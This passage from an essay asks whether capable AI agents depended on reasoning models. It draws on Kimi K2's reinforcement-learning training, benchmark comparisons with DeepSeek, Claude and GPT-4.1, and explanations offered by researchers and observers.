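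Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. It turned GitHub issues and proposed code changes into software tasks with tests, and built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. The system addressed the slow testing that had held DeepSeek back.

Moonshot compared K2 with other models that had no thinking mode or had it turned off. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, agents again deal with simulated customers:

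| Model | SWE-bench Verified | τ²-bench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.8% | 66.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 54.4% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 38.8% | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.4% | 37.3% | 24.7% |

K2 also did much better on SWE-bench Verified than R1, which scored 49.2 per cent with long reasoning. K2's design is similar to that of V3, the model R1 was built on, but K2 has about 50 per cent more parameters, and the companies tested their models in different scaffolds. V3 scored 13 points higher than Claude Opus 4 in competition mathematics but fixed little more than half as many software issues. In both comparisons, skill at hard reasoning problems was evidently a poor guide to skill as an agent.

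Moonshot chose these comparisons and left out models with thinking turned on, which made K2 look better. *Born To Be Agentic*, an independent summary of the release, describes K2 as better than the open models but only middling among the closed ones. Even so, K2 fixed two-thirds of these issues without long thinking, which is strong evidence that a capable agent doesn't have to reason at length before it acts.

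K2 is weaker evidence that agents could have been built without reasoning *training*. Its reinforcement learning included mathematics, logic puzzles and competition programming, the same kinds of problems used to train R1 to reason. Moonshot also used its earlier reasoning model, Kimi K1.5, to write some of the answers K2 was trained on. K2 therefore benefited from reasoning models even though it wasn't sold as one, and nobody could have trained it in quite this way in 2023.

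Moonshot warned that K2 could write too much on hard reasoning tasks or when a tool's description was unclear, and that it sometimes ran out of space before finishing a tool request. The company credits the simulated practice with significant improvements, but it did not report how the same model would have scored without it. K2's performance suggests that practice in acting matters more to an agent than long thinking at each step, but an experiment that removed the practice would be much better evidence.

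In its launch announcement for K2, Moonshot wrote that a general agent uses thinking and visual understanding, and that it planned to add both. It released K2 Thinking, a version with long thinking, on 6 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*).

K2 Thinking fixed 71.3 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 5.5 points more than K2 had in July. On a similar test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.1 per cent. It could also make 200 to 300 tool requests in a row without help, according to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 60.2 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for people.

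Moonshot had also improved K2's programming as an agent and doubled its context length in September, so thinking was not the only change. Even if thinking produced all of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, it added much less than the 27 points that separated K2 from DeepSeek-V3. Thinking may have mattered more on long searches, where an agent has to keep revising what it is looking for.

### Why training could have produced reasoning models first

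R1 and K2 suggest another explanation for why reasoning models arrived before capable agents. Both may have come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with neither depending on the other. Reasoning models would then have come first because answers in mathematics and competition programming are easy to check, and agents later because developers first had to build environments to train them in.

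DeepSeek's figures imply that R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training. If each had taken five minutes to check, one machine would have needed about 50 years to check them all. Moonshot's 10,000 environments could finish the checks in under two days, but a company has to build such a system first. It also needs tasks, and Moonshot says that real environments are hard to provide in large numbers because of cost, complexity, privacy and limited access.

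Other companies appear to have reached the same solution as Moonshot. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites technical reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2, all from Chinese developers, as evidence that synthetic data had become the core of reinforcement learning for agents. The paper criticizes the developers for releasing neither the data nor detailed instructions for making it. The developers may well have seen the data as an important advantage over competitors.

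This common-cause explanation accounts for some things that a lack of reasoning alone does not. If it is right, early reasoning models should have been good at mathematics but clumsy with tools, as R1 and the early o1 were. Agents should also have become dependable at programming, where tests can check the work, before they became dependable at errands on the web. If reasoning had been the main obstacle, we might expect errands to have come first, since hiring a concert hall takes much less thought than repairing an unfamiliar program.

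Other evidence fits less well. DeepSeek said that an environment for tool use is not hard to build, which suggests that cost was not what kept R1 from learning to make at least simple tool requests. DeepSeek may have had other priorities. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a good programming agent before Anthropic had released any reasoning model. That fits a common cause only if Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

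Even if reasoning models and capable agents had a common cause, agents could still have depended partly on reasoning. Reasoning models wrote training examples for K2, and longer reasoning could have produced the first successes that agents needed to learn from. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train two copies of the same base model on the same agent tasks, with only one copy trained in reasoning first. K2 doesn't provide this comparison because Moonshot combined reasoning and agent practice in its training.

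### How developers and observers explain the change

Shunyu Yao, who led the work on ReAct and later joined OpenAI, wrote in *The Second Half* that "RL finally generalizes", meaning reinforcement learning had begun to work across many kinds of task. Yao credited a recipe that uses language and reasoning. In this account, reasoning is part of what lets training teach a model to act, a stronger role than somewhat improving a finished agent.

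K2 is only partial evidence against Yao's view. It shows that an agent can work without *long* reasoning, but ReAct's written thoughts were short, and K2 could still write a few lines before a tool request. Yao's broader idea of reasoning is consistent with K2, but it doesn't imply that agents had to wait for models like o1. Yao also had a personal stake in the question, having helped invent ReAct's method of combining reasoning with action.

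Some people give more weight to practice in acting. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair suspected that Claude worked well in a loop with programming tools because Anthropic had trained it on very similar interactions, according to AI Engineer. A former Anthropic researcher's account supports this guess. Shunyu Yao, a physicist by training and not the ReAct creator of the same name, lists research on programming agents and tool use in large-scale reinforcement learning among his main contributions at Anthropic, and says it went into Claude 3.7.

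A researcher's list of achievements naturally emphasises their own work, but the claim is specific and agrees with Anthropic's statement that it had trained the model as an agent. The claim does not show whether this agent training mattered more than the training behind the model's new thinking mode.

The o1 team's recollections fit the common-cause explanation in one respect, which is that they place the breakthrough in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A team member told Sequoia Capital that they had spent a long time trying to teach language models mathematics and other kinds of reasoning, and became convinced when the models began to approach problems differently. But the team was speaking just after o1's release, when it was easy to see which experiments had led to it, and researchers whose methods failed during the same years are less likely to give podcast interviews about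 them.

Douglas's explanation, that agents lacked "the extra nines of reliability", is compatible with either kind of training. Rewarding whole runs seems well suited to the problem, because an agent gets no reward if it completes 19 steps correctly and fails the twentieth. Reasoning training alone did little to improve reliability in DeepSeek's case, where R1's 80% time horizon was hardly longer than V3's. Douglas worked at Anthropic, which was selling agents by the time of the interview, so he had an interest in presenting unreliability as a problem that further training would solve.

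Willison, who credited reasoning with finally making tools work, has less to gain from that claim because he doesn't sell models. He was probably right that reasoning and tools worked very well together, but the models that impressed him had been trained to combine them. OpenAI, for example, had trained o3 to use web search as part of its reasoning. R1 could also reason at length, but DeepSeek reported that it could not use a search engine to improve its answers.
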